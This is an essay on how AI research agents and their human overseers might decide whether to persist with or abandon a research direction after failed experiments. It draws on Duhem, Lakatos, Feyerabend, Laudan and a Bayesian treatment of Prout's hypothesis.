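# When research agents should persist after failed experiments and when they should abandon a direction

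## Why a failed experiment does not say what failed

An experiment tests an idea together with everything else the test needs, such as correct code, clean samples and suitable settings. Philosophers call these other requirements auxiliary assumptions. A bad result can come from any of them or from the idea itself, which makes it hard to decide whether to continue a line of work after its experiments fail. Philosophers of science have argued about that decision for more than a century. Human researchers have always faced it, and it is now also a practical matter for people who oversee AI research agents, which are language models that choose, code and run experiments in a loop, often for hours without supervision.

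### One bad run

Suppose an AI research agent tests whether a new training method improves a small language model. It trains one model with the usual method and one with the new method, then compares their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual method gives a loss of 3.750 and the new one 3.760, so the new method did worse. There are at least four possible explanations: luck, a bug in the new code, settings that suit only the old method, and a bad idea.

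A new method can do worse than the baseline by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same recipe run twice gives two different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs that differed only in these random elements. The gap between two single runs varies more, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. So if the new method made no difference at all, it would do worse by 0.010 or more in roughly one comparison in five. Repeating both recipes with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random elements, can show whether the gap is real. With ten seeds for each recipe, the uncertainty in the average gap falls below 0.004, small enough for a real gap of 0.010 to stand out.

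*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that its team compared recipes on the assumption that a rerun would return the same score, without checking it. When they later changed only the seed, the spread between training runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote. They had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

A bug needs a different check, because rerunning faulty code reproduces the fault. The agent can switch the new component off and confirm that the old score comes back, or give the component a tiny input whose correct output it can work out by hand. Some bugs are visible in the results. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which experimental conditions that should have differed gave bit-identical outputs, so the code was not varying what it should have. Other bugs can be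 mistaken for a flaw in the idea. In *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), an agent hit an out-of-memory error and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It later found that the code was building a large matrix it did not need. Without the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

A new method can fail because its settings are unsuitable, which neither rerunning the experiment nor reading the code will reveal. Researchers have usually tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for the old method, and the new one may need a different value. The agent has to test a range of learning rates for both methods and compare each at its best. If the gap closes, it came from the tuning. Scale can mislead in a similar way, and Zimmer and colleagues let their agent use small trial runs only to catch bugs, not to draw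 any conclusions.

No single check shows that an idea is wrong. That conclusion becomes reasonable when the code is sound, both methods are well tuned and repeated runs still show no gain, but even then the results only limit how large a gain could be. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tests whether one constraint on a model's weights improves training over a simpler one. It used three seeds for nearly every configuration and reported how large an improvement the 95% intervals still allowed. For one version of the constraint, the limit was 0.0049 in loss at the smallest of three training budgets and 0.0003 at the largest. That is enough to abandon this version if a gain of 0.01 is needed, but a different version could still do better, since a negative result holds only for the recipe tested. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous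 AI Research* makes the same point about agents' experiments in model training.

Other explanations besides these four are possible. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, classifies the ways they miss a real one. Some agents leave out a control condition or run too few samples to see the pattern. Others do the experiment correctly but misread the data.

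### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the general argument early in the twentieth century. Write H for the idea under test, A for all the auxiliary assumptions together, and E for the result that H and A jointly imply. Then:

- If H and A are both true, E occurs.
- E does not occur.
- Therefore H and A are not both true.

If a hypothesis H and a set of assumptions A together predict a result E, then failing to observe E shows only that H or at least one assumption in A is false. To conclude that H is false, we also need every assumption in A to be true, and A is usually a long list in which one false member is enough to spoil the prediction. For example, if H is "the new method lowers the loss", A includes "the code does what the method prescribes", "the learning rate suits the method" and "chance did not hide the gain".

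Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* describes a case from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener deduced that, if so, a beam and its reflection should interfere to form alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with everything Wiener observed.

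The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs.

A logically possible repair may still be a bad one, and it can be hard to tell in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two well-known cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory either, and astronomers again proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan, but this repair failed. The first satisfactory explanation came from Einstein's general theory of relativity.

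Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the source of an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. An AI training experiment seems to lie somewhere between the two. The agent can test one function by itself, change one seed or swap one component, often with little compute. Wiener could not isolate parts of the theory of light in this way. But the parts of a training experiment still interact. The right learning rate depends on the method, for example, so nobody can verify the settings before testing the idea.

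### Believing an idea and working on it

After the failed run, the agent must decide how much to lower its confidence in the method and whether its next experiment should test this method or something else. It can use Bayes' rule to update its confidence. The choice of the next experiment depends on that confidence, but also on the resources each option requires and what the agent could gain from it.

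Fischer's *Scientific Promise* (2026) distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means choosing to work on it. Fischer traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who drew it in 1977. For example, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, much of the research of the time favoured stomach acid as the cause. A careful doctor had no good reason yet to accept the bacterial theory, but had good reason to want it tested. Conversely, mathematicians could fully accept David Hilbert's theory of invariants, a piece of algebra, and find little left to do, because it solved a long-standing problem and marked the end of a research programme.

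*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce the idea that pursuit can be treated as an investment under uncertainty. The researcher weighs the value of the possible results, and the chance of getting them, against the cost. To use invented figures for the training example, suppose the overseer now gives the method a one in ten chance of working. Reruns that would settle the matter cost $50, and a working method would save $5,000 in later training. The expected saving is $500, so the reruns are worth buying even though the overseer thinks the method will probably fail. If the reruns cost $2,000, the overseer would have reason to stop, even with the same estimate of the method's chances.

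The decision to keep testing an idea sometimes depends little on whether the researcher believes it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or excluded it, so the search was worthwhile for sceptics too. More often belief does matter, because each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. But that chance is only one factor in the decision, and a rival idea that is more promising or takes fewer resources to test can justify leaving one that the agent still thinks is probably true. An overseer who reads "abandoned, does not work" in an agent's report therefore can't tell whether the agent judged the idea false or only decided that the next test would take too many resources.

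### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can give up a true idea or hold on to a false one. Duhem saw physicists make both mistakes. Some hastily discard a well-built theory that needed only a slight correction, and others keep repairing a theory that is fundamentally unsound. He left the choice between correcting a theory and abandoning it to what he called good sense, and he conceded that in a long dispute each side claims to have it.

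An agent that persists with a false idea uses time and money it could have spent on other ideas. This spending is recorded, and it varies widely. Ma and colleagues put a complete run of their research system at roughly $10 to $20 in model fees, while the longest of Prime Intellect's runs occupied eight high-end GPUs for about eight days. An agent that gives up a true idea loses everything the idea would have brought, but that loss is not recorded. This error is probably also harder to discover, because an agent that persists keeps producing results that could change its mind, while one that drops a direction gets no further evidence about it unless somebody else takes it up.

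AI research agents sometimes persist too long and sometimes give up too early. According to Ma and colleagues, existing agents tend either to keep adjusting the settings of a fundamentally flawed design or to jump to a new idea and discard what they had learned. They also warn that when a run works properly but finds a small or negative effect, an automatic rule based only on how bad the score is can treat it as a broken run and reject the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Zimmer and colleagues saw agents abandon methods after simple crashes, and they warn that an agent may also stay too long on an unproductive direction, especially when the research plan lacks detail. These observations from practice do not establish which error is more common.

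Abandoning a false hypothesis promptly helps an agent little if it has nothing better to try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to come up with new approaches once experiments had falsified those hypotheses.

### What an AI research agent does

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, before today's language models. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran those experiments with laboratory robotics. It then revised the probability of each hypothesis, so it expressed the effect of a failed prediction in explicit numbers.

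In a current AI research agent, a language model does the reasoning, mostly in prose. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model tools such as a command line and a code editor, some form of memory, and standing instructions. Zimmer and colleagues built a harness in which every experiment follows eight steps: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyse, record, commit (save a labelled version of the code) and iterate. The agent writes up each experiment in a running report under fixed headings. It has to explain under "Analysis" why the approach did or did not work, and under "Next Steps" what to try based on the results. The agent therefore records what it blames for a failure separately from its decision about what to pursue.

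Those entries may matter more than a human's lab notes, because a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time. At the start of each session and after every reset, the agent re-reads the report, a to-do list and the log of saved versions. Its earlier verdict may be most of what it then knows about an experiment. If it wrote "does not scale" after seeing only an out-of-memory error, later sessions start from that mistaken conclusion.

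The human provides the research question, code, data and computing budget, and approves the plan. After that, the human occasionally reads the report and changes priorities. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' case studies, the agent worked through more than forty experiments in a session of over twenty hours without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in the company's own research, where people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents there still need a good deal of steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

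By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human work, and the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents. At that ratio, people can choose the directions, but they can hardly diagnose every failed run themselves. The overseer mostly sees that the agent dropped an idea and the reason it gave. To judge that reason, the overseer needs to know whether the agent reran the seeds, tested the code and retuned the settings before it stopped. The simplest way to find out is to require the agent to record those checks alongside its decision to drop the idea.

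## Philosophers' arguments about when to give up a theory

An agent that has rerun the seeds, tested the code and retuned the settings can still blame a failed experiment on something else, because there is always another auxiliary assumption that could be wrong. Revising one such assumption to save an idea is ordinary good practice. Philosophers disagree about whether it is still reasonable by the fifth or tenth revision, after a long run of disconfirming results, and about whether anyone can tell at the time.

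### The case against holding on

The word "tenacity" began as a term of criticism in Peirce's *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), which compares four ways of settling what to believe. Someone who follows the "method of tenacity" picks an answer they like, repeats it to themselves, dwells on whatever supports it and turns away from anything that might disturb it. Peirce granted that such people are decisive. But they meet others who hold opposite opinions just as confidently, and eventually this makes them doubt their own. The other three methods are to follow an authority, to believe what seems agreeable to reason, and to do science. He argued that only science can be done wrongly by its own standards, because the test of whether someone is following it does not depend on that person's feelings and purposes.

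Peirce was criticizing the refusal to look at evidence. His argument does not apply to most persistence in research, because a researcher who records ten failed tests of an idea and plans an eleventh is still looking at evidence. It may apply to an AI research agent that works alone for a day and mostly re-reads its own notes, since the agent encounters few of the contrary opinions that Peirce expected to break the habit of ignoring evidence.

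Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, wanted researchers to name in advance the result that would make them give up a theory. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher in London, began from Popper's views and moved some way from them. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), a posthumous collection of his papers, Lakatos describes naming this result in advance as Popper's standard of intellectual honesty.

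Popper knew that no experiment disproves a theory conclusively, but he thought that anyone who waits for conclusive disproof will wait forever and learn nothing. He proposed that scientists decide beforehand which assumptions to treat as unproblematic, and then reject the theory if a well-tested result contradicts it. He allowed them to rescue the theory with a new auxiliary assumption only if the assumption made the theory easier to test.

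Popper's rule fits the history of physics badly. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly account for the moon's motion, so physicists who strictly obeyed the rule would have dropped the theory soon after it appeared. By Lakatos's count, astronomers took eighty-five years to go from accepting Mercury's orbit as an anomaly, a result that the theory fails to explain, to accepting it as a refutation of Newton. Popper's rule implies that they were irrationally slow.

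Popper conceded in a 1940 footnote that some dogmatism in defending a theory is valuable, because scientists would otherwise abandon the theory before finding out how strong it was. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that scientists specify in advance what result would refute a theory. Lakatos noticed the conflict and took the footnote as a sign that Popper was becoming aware of a difficulty in his own philosophy. Popper did not say in the footnote how much dogmatism is useful.

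### Why science may need commitment

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued in the opening chapter of *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, that Popper had mistaken a rare part of science for the whole. Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, consists of solving puzzles within a theory that the researcher takes for granted. For example, a chemist might guess that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth, or a physiologist might guess that one ingredient in the diet is making the laboratory rats obese. If the guess fails, the researcher tries another or drops the puzzle, but doesn't conclude that the theory is wrong. Kuhn wrote that "only the practitioner is blamed, not his tools."

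Kuhn thought this commitment useful for two reasons. Nature is too complicated to explore at random, so researchers need a theory to direct their attention. Applying a theory persistently and in great detail also gives them definite expectations, so they learn exactly where it fails. If the failures are severe, or if the best people in the field fail repeatedly at the same point, the profession may begin to blame the theory, which Kuhn called a crisis. He did not say how many failures produce a crisis, and Lakatos complained that a Kuhnian crisis is a psychological event, a kind of contagious panic, with no particular rational cause.

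This argument applies only to a theory with a long record of solved puzzles. It explains why a physics student whose pendulum experiment gives the wrong result should suspect the pendulum and not the theory. A training method that an AI research agent has just proposed has no such record, so the agent cannot defend it by citing the patience of Newtonian astronomers. In Kuhn's terms, the method is the individual's own conjecture, the part of normal science that researchers routinely test and drop. The "tools" here are what the agent relies on without testing, such as the mathematics of gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

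Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, went further than Kuhn about commitment. In one of his examples, which Lakatos retells, the physicist D. C. Miller said in his 1925 presidential address to the American Physical Society that he had "overwhelming evidence" of an ether drift. Physicists had once supposed that light travels through a medium called the ether, and a measurable drift of the earth through it would have contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. The audience stayed committed to Einstein's theory. Polanyi concluded that no set of objective rules can explain which theories scientists accept or reject.

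Miller's audience in 1925 turned out to be right to set aside his result, though nobody could fault it at the time. According to Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who also wrote a chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave, it took about twenty-five years before anyone satisfactorily explained the disturbances in Miller's measurements. But the good outcome does not show that the physicists' commitment alone justified their decision, and Lakatos thought he could give a better reason for it. Einstein's theory had been successfully predicting new facts, while supporters of the ether had spent decades adjusting their theory to fit known results.

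### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, separated refuting a theory from rejecting it, which Popper's rule had joined. Refuting a theory means showing that it conflicts with accepted results, while rejecting it means eliminating it from science. After a refutation, scientists may reasonably keep the theory while they look for the fault. Lakatos later explained that rejecting a line of research means deciding to stop working on it.

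Lakatos also argued that scientists should judge research programmes rather than single theories, because a theory's defenders can always alter it. A research programme is a series of theories in which each one modifies the last while some central claims, the "hard core", stay fixed. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A programme also has a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends light. Its "negative heuristic" is the rule that when a prediction fails, scientists working in the programme must change the belt and not blame the hard core.

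A programme also has a "positive heuristic", a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton first worked out the orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun, treating both as points. His own third law ruled that model out, so he let the sun and the planet revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets with no forces between them, gave the sun and planets size, worked on spinning and wobbling balls, and let the planets attract one another. According to Lakatos, only at about this stage did Newton begin to look more anxiously at the facts. Because he already knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, he would have learned little from a mismatch between one of them and the observations.

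Researchers in a programme can protect its hard core from any contrary evidence, so Lakatos needed a standard for judging the changes they make to their theories. He considered a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each one adds or reinterprets auxiliary assumptions to deal with an anomaly, and keeps at least the unrefuted content of the one before.

- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out.
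- It is empirically progressive if, in addition, observation confirms some of these new predictions.
- It is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise.

Lakatos relaxed the requirement for empirical confirmation when judging a whole research programme. Every change must still predict something new, but these predictions need to be confirmed only "every now and then".

Lakatos called a repair to a theory ad hoc if it predicts nothing new. He also used the term for a repair whose new predictions all fail. For example, experiments quickly refuted the physicist George Fitzgerald's testable version of the proposal that bodies contract as they move through the ether. Finally, Lakatos called a repair ad hoc if it succeeds but the research programme's plan did not suggest it. This last fault matters because a clever person can produce a string of lucky patches with no common idea behind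 them.

In the training example, suppose the hard core is the claim that a new constraint on a model's weights improves learning, and the first run does worse than the baseline. The agent might propose that the constraint needs a lower learning rate, and predict that with this change the method will beat the baseline at two untried model sizes. This repair adds content that a few more runs can test. The agent might instead propose that the constraint doesn't help on this dataset, which accounts for the failure but predicts nothing further.

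The second repair might still be true, since many ideas work in fewer cases than their inventors hoped. Lakatos's standard measures whether a change has taught researchers anything new, not whether the change is correct. He acknowledged that his rules describe only a game unless some further principle connects success at prediction with truth. An overseer therefore has no reason to fault an agent for narrowing its claim after a failure, as long as the agent reports the narrower claim as a loss.

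### The planet that misbehaves

Lakatos's best-known illustration is an imaginary story about a physicist before Einstein who uses Newton's laws and the known starting conditions to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet. The planet strays from the calculated path.

The physicist keeps Newton's theory and suggests that an unknown planet, *p′*, is pulling *p* off course. He calculates its mass and orbit. The planet is too small to see with any existing telescope, so an astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger one. Three years later the telescope is ready, and the astronomer finds no planet.

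The physicist now suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides *p′*. He works out where the cloud must be and asks for money to send up a satellite, which finds no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field in that region disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Then either somebody thinks of another auxiliary assumption or, in Lakatos's words, the story is "buried in the dusty volumes of periodicals" and nobody mentions it again.

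If any of these searches had succeeded, Newtonians would have celebrated a triumph. Lakatos first used the story to make much the same point as Duhem, but some thirty pages later he used it as an example of progress. Each repair did predict something new and testable, so the series is theoretically progressive. But he then added that each prediction is "in the end verified", after three apparent refutations. This contradicts his first version of the story, in which every search fails and no later result reverses the failures.

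The story could end with a discovery like that of Neptune or with the physicist having spent grant money on objects that do not exist, and events up to the second satellite would be the same either way. Lakatos's definitions classify both versions correctly once they are over. They don't help the physicist decide whether to apply for the next grant, because he has predicted something new each time and the confirmation that should come every now and then has not come yet.

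Lakatos accepted much of this. He wrote that research programmes may take decades to produce their first confirmed novel fact, and that critics should treat young ones leniently. Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights took about a century. Lakatos also denied that experiments overthrow a programme at the time they are done. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 looked for motion through the ether and found none, but physicists came to regard it as a decisive refutation only some twenty-five years later, when Einstein's programme had explained the result and predicted much else. Lakatos held that even a degenerating programme should be eliminated only when a rival explains its successes and goes on to predict more.

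His example of a programme in decline is Niels Bohr's early quantum theory. It had made spectacular progress, but in its last years its supporters were mostly patching it. For one class of molecular spectra, the theory gave a formula containing m², which experiments contradicted. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the data but had no basis in the theory. Wave mechanics, which appeared in 1924, soon explained such fixes and predicted new effects, so physicists switched to it.

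### Feyerabend's two principles and the time limit

In his chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave, Feyerabend defends persistence more generally. Under his principle of tenacity, scientists should pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it meets considerable difficulties. He argues that theories improve, so a later version may resolve difficulties that the first could not. He also argues that different experimenters make different mistakes, so perfect agreement between a theory and all the evidence would be suspicious even if the theory were true.

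Paul Feyerabend's most interesting reason for keeping a theory that conflicts with the evidence is that a good new theory will do so for a while, until the auxiliary sciences catch up. Testing Copernicus's claim that the earth moves required a theory of motion, a theory of the atmosphere and an account of how telescopes and eyes work. Nobody could expect all of these to improve at the same time as the astronomy. Something similar could happen to a new training method tested with software and settings that engineers developed for the old one, although an agent can usually rewrite software faster than seventeenth-century scientists could develop optics.

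The principle of tenacity lets scientists keep a theory whatever the facts, so facts alone can no longer force them to give it up. Feyerabend's solution was a second principle, proliferation, under which scientists should keep inventing and developing alternatives even while the current theory is doing well. An alternative that explains a tolerable oddity can turn it into a serious objection to the current theory. For instance, he argued that physicists could not have used Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, to refute the existing theory of heat directly. They needed the rival theory that heat is the motion of molecules to understand what the jittering meant.

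Feyerabend thought Kuhn was wrong to place commitment and competition in separate periods. Nineteenth-century physics contained at least three incompatible approaches at once (mechanics, the theory of heat and electrodynamics), and the conflicts among them led to relativity and quantum theory. On this view, it is harmless or even useful for some people to persist with a theory as long as others are working on something else. These arguments do not settle the division of labour, meaning how many scientists should persist and how many should work on alternatives.

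A single agent with a fixed budget can't follow both principles fully, because testing alternatives leaves fewer runs for the main idea. It can follow them in a limited way by writing down at least one rival explanation for its results and choosing experiments for which the explanations predict different outcomes. Feyerabend did not discuss the resources needed to pursue alternatives, and leaving them out makes it easier to recommend alternatives without limit.

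Feyerabend supported Lakatos against Kuhn for most of his chapter, then criticised him. Lakatos judges a programme by whether its changes turn out to be progressive or degenerating. Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme may recover and advance for a long time, so nobody can act on the judgement without knowing how long to wait. If Lakatos set a limit of ten years, he would face the same complaint that critics had made about Popper, who they said rejected theories before they could show their strength: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" The standards are therefore arbitrary with a time limit and only a "verbal ornament" without one. In a related objection, Kuhn wrote that unless Lakatos gave criteria scientists could use at the time, he had told them nothing.

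### Does Lakatos's reply work?

Lakatos replied that both critics had confused appraising a programme, which his standards were meant to do, with advising people what to do. He held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but may not deny the programme's poor public record. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game as long as one does not deceive oneself about the risk.

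Lakatos leaves the question of when to stop unanswered. He permits the physicist in his story to ask for as many more satellites as he likes, provided that he admits how the earlier searches went. Feyerabend had said that a scientist cannot determine what to do from Lakatos's standards, and Lakatos agreed.

The reply does save the standards from being empty, because it requires researchers to keep an honest record, which many would find uncomfortable. The physicist has to say before each launch what he expects to find, and afterwards he may not count the missing dust cloud as a discovery about magnetic fields. The record also lets someone else compare the programme with its rivals, which the physicist may be badly placed to do.

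Lakatos also wrote that people who stick to degenerating programmes can do so mostly in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. This is advice about what to do, so it revives the objection. A foundation deciding whether to pay for the third satellite needs to know how many failures are too many, just as the physicist did. Lakatos conceded that such decisions may be controversial and require common sense. The foundation can use his standards to identify which facts to weigh, but it must decide for itself how many failures justify refusing the money.

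An AI research agent is always in the position of the physicist asking for a grant, because it has no time or money of its own and an overseer pays for the computing power each run uses. Lakatos's view that a scientist may persist with a failing theory therefore does not apply to the agent in any simple way. The overseer has to decide whether to keep funding the work, as a grant foundation would.

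An overseer can stop work on an idea without claiming that it is false, an option the debate mostly ignored. Feyerabend's argument is strong against a time limit meant to separate good theories from bad ones, because a theory does not become false when the limit passes. But if the money for twenty more runs would do more good elsewhere, the overseer can stop at twenty for that reason alone. The exact number may still be somewhat arbitrary, but the reason for having a limit is sound. Neither Lakatos nor Feyerabend consistently distinguished believing a theory from working on it.

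### Laudan and the rate of progress

Larry Laudan made the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it central to his account in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He judged what he called research traditions, which resemble Lakatos's programmes, by the problems they solve. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, after subtracting its anomalies and conceptual difficulties. But he thought it was always rational to pursue a tradition whose balance is improving faster than its rivals', even if the balance itself is still much lower.

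Suppose an old research tradition has solved 200 problems, two of them in the past year, and a new one has solved ten, six of them in the past year. On Laudan's view, a scientist can consistently accept the old tradition and use it to build bridges while spending working hours on the new one. His examples included Galileo's physics, which at first explained far less than Aristotle's, and John Dalton's atomic theory, which interested chemists mainly for its promise.

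A direction's rate of progress is more useful for choosing the next experiment than anything in Lakatos, because it is available at the time and a flat rate is a reason to change direction. But it still requires a time limit, because a rate has to be measured over some period. Suppose a direction lowers a model's loss by 0.30 in its first ten experiments and by 0.01 in the next twenty. Its average gain is about 0.010 per experiment over all thirty, but only 0.0005 over the last twenty. A rival direction that has gained 0.05 in ten experiments, or 0.005 each, looks worse if we use the first average and ten times better if we use the second. Most people would trust the recent figure here, but a programme between two breakthroughs would look equally flat.

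A direction's past rate of progress can also be a poor guide to its future rate. New directions often start with easy gains, so an agent that always moved to the fastest-improving direction might make the easy gains in many directions and finish none. An untried idea has no past rate to judge it by.

More recent philosophers have therefore looked for signs of promise in the idea itself. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, in *Epistemic Justification in the Context of Pursuit* (2014), ask whether a young theory is reasonably consistent, whether its claims support one another, and whether it explains anything. They also require a "programmatic character", meaning the theory comes with some way of tackling its open problems. This resembles Lakatos's positive heuristic and is worth checking after a failure. An agent whose idea suggests a specific next test is in a better position than one trying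 settings at random, even if both have failed equally often.

The accounts by Duerr and Fischer that treat research as an investment also include the cost of each test and the value of a success. None of this work gives a formula that everybody accepts. Jamie Shaw's *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022) draws on Feyerabend to question whether there can be even minimal criteria for which ideas to pursue, given how often unpromising ones have later succeeded. That worry has less force for an overseer who cannot fund every idea, because choosing without any criteria would be haphazard.

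### Commitment and the weight of evidence

In *Grit* (2019), the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul question an assumption behind the arguments so far, that a committed researcher and a detached observer should interpret the same failures in the same way. They discuss people with hard long-term goals, for whom a setback is real evidence that they will not succeed. Such people often give up because they lose confidence that trying will work, while someone with grit keeps that confidence for longer. Morton and Paul ask whether staying confident can be rational or is just wishful thinking.

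Some philosophers argue that it can be rational, within limits, to keep pursuing a difficult goal despite evidence that one will fail. Evidence does not determine exactly when a person must change their mind, and reasonable people can differ in how much they require first. Someone pursuing a difficult goal may therefore adopt a policy of requiring more evidence before concluding that they will fail. This makes sense because discouragement can make a setback look worse than it is, and because a person who wrongly concludes that they will fail stops trying and never discovers the mistake. A detached observer doesn't need this policy and may reasonably lose confidence earlier. Even under the policy, the person must accept that they will fail if the evidence is strong enough. Whether the policy is reasonable also depends on the person's circumstances, and someone who would be badly harmed by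 failure may do better to give up sooner.

One objection is that commitment should change what a person does without changing what they believe. If success would be worth a great deal, a researcher can keep going while still believing the chance of success is one in twenty. Overestimating that chance only adds the risk of spending too much. The objection seems right for a research agent that can state a probability and then act on it. Morton and Paul's case is stronger for people, who may find it hard to work for years on something they expect to fail.

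Their argument also fits some research questions better than others. Effort can make it true that a runner finishes a marathon, but not that a bacterium causes ulcers. The question "Can we get this training method to work?" falls between these cases, because a persistent engineer may change the method until it does work. Determination cannot change the answer to "Does this method, as specified, lower the loss?" An agent's stubbornness about getting a method to work should therefore not affect its report on whether the method, as specified, lowers the loss.

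If a higher threshold is ever legitimate, the researcher must set it before seeing the results. Raising it after each failure would make the belief immune to evidence, which is very close to what Peirce condemned.

### What the arguments leave to the overseer

The philosophers discussed here disagree about nearly everything else, but their arguments give an overseer reasons to want much the same log. It should include the central claim that the agent is protecting. After each failure, it should record the assumption the agent blames and the new result its repair predicts, with the prediction dated before the test. It should then record whether the prediction came true, so that the overseer can see when a repair only explains the last failure. The log should also include the same entries for at least one rival direction, because a record of failures means little until someone compares it with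 what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

An overseer could use such a log to distinguish Lakatos's physicist from a person who launches satellites without saying what they are for. The log would not show whether to launch the next satellite, because that depends on how likely the search was to find the planet if it existed, how plausible the planet was to begin with, and how much the satellite costs. Lakatos gives none of these figures in his story.

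## Calculating how much a failure should count and whether to try again

The physicist in Lakatos's story has to decide how much each empty search should lower his confidence that the missing planet exists. Bayes' rule gives his confidence after a search (the posterior) if he can supply three numbers. These are his confidence before the search (the prior), the chance of finding nothing if the planet exists, and the chance of finding nothing if it doesn't.

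### Dividing the blame between an idea and its test

Let H again be the idea, A the auxiliary assumptions, and F the failure that H and A together ruled out. Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | not-H) × P(not-H)]

If H is true, F can happen only when A is false. So, provided that H and A are independent of each other:

P(F | H) = P(F | H and not-A) × P(not-A)

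The standard worked example is the 1815 proposal by William Prout, an English doctor, that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine didn't seem to fit, because chemists measured its atomic weight at 35.83, not 36. In his own papers, reprinted with notes in *Elements and Atoms*, Prout arrived at exactly 36 by adjusting the measured density of a chlorine compound, on the grounds that similar measurements of other gases had been slightly wrong.

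In 1989, the Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach asked whether it was rational to blame the measurement. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports their figures. They gave Prout's hypothesis (H) a prior of 0.9, because its supporters were fairly sure of it, and the accuracy of the measurements (A) a prior of 0.6. The following likelihoods lead to their results. If H is false, chlorine could have any atomic weight, so the chance of measuring one particular hundredth between two whole numbers is about 0.01. If H is true and the measurement is faulty, a figure fairly near 36 is somewhat more likely, say 0.02.

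- P(F | H) = 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008
- P(F | not-H) = 0.01
- P(F) = 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0082
- P(H | F) = 0.0072 / 0.0082 = 0.88
- P(A | F) = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.0082 = 0.07

The probability of Prout's hypothesis (H) barely changes, while confidence in the measurements falls sharply. If H starts at 0.7 instead, the posteriors are 0.65 for H and 0.21 for the measurements, so the failure still counts mostly against the measurements.

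Better measurements change the answer. With A at 0.95 and everything else the same, the probability of Prout's hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.47. Something like this happened over the following decades. The Belgian chemist Jean Servais Stas carried out a long series of analyses hoping to vindicate Prout, but in 1860 he reported that his results contradicted the hypothesis.

The explanation came in 1919, when Francis Aston separated atoms by mass and found that chlorine has at least two isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights), with weights of 35 and 37, according to the FRIB Nuclear Data Group's *35Cl*. *Francis Aston and the mass spectrograph* (Squires, 1998) explains that chemical methods give only the average over a very large number of atoms. A mixture of three light atoms to one heavy one averages 35.5. So Prout's hypothesis was false as he stated it, though the idea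 of common building blocks was partly right. The old measurement was also wrong, since the modern average is about 35.45. Howson and Urbach therefore correctly attribute the mismatch to the measurement, but their calculation still gives a false hypothesis a probability of 0.88.
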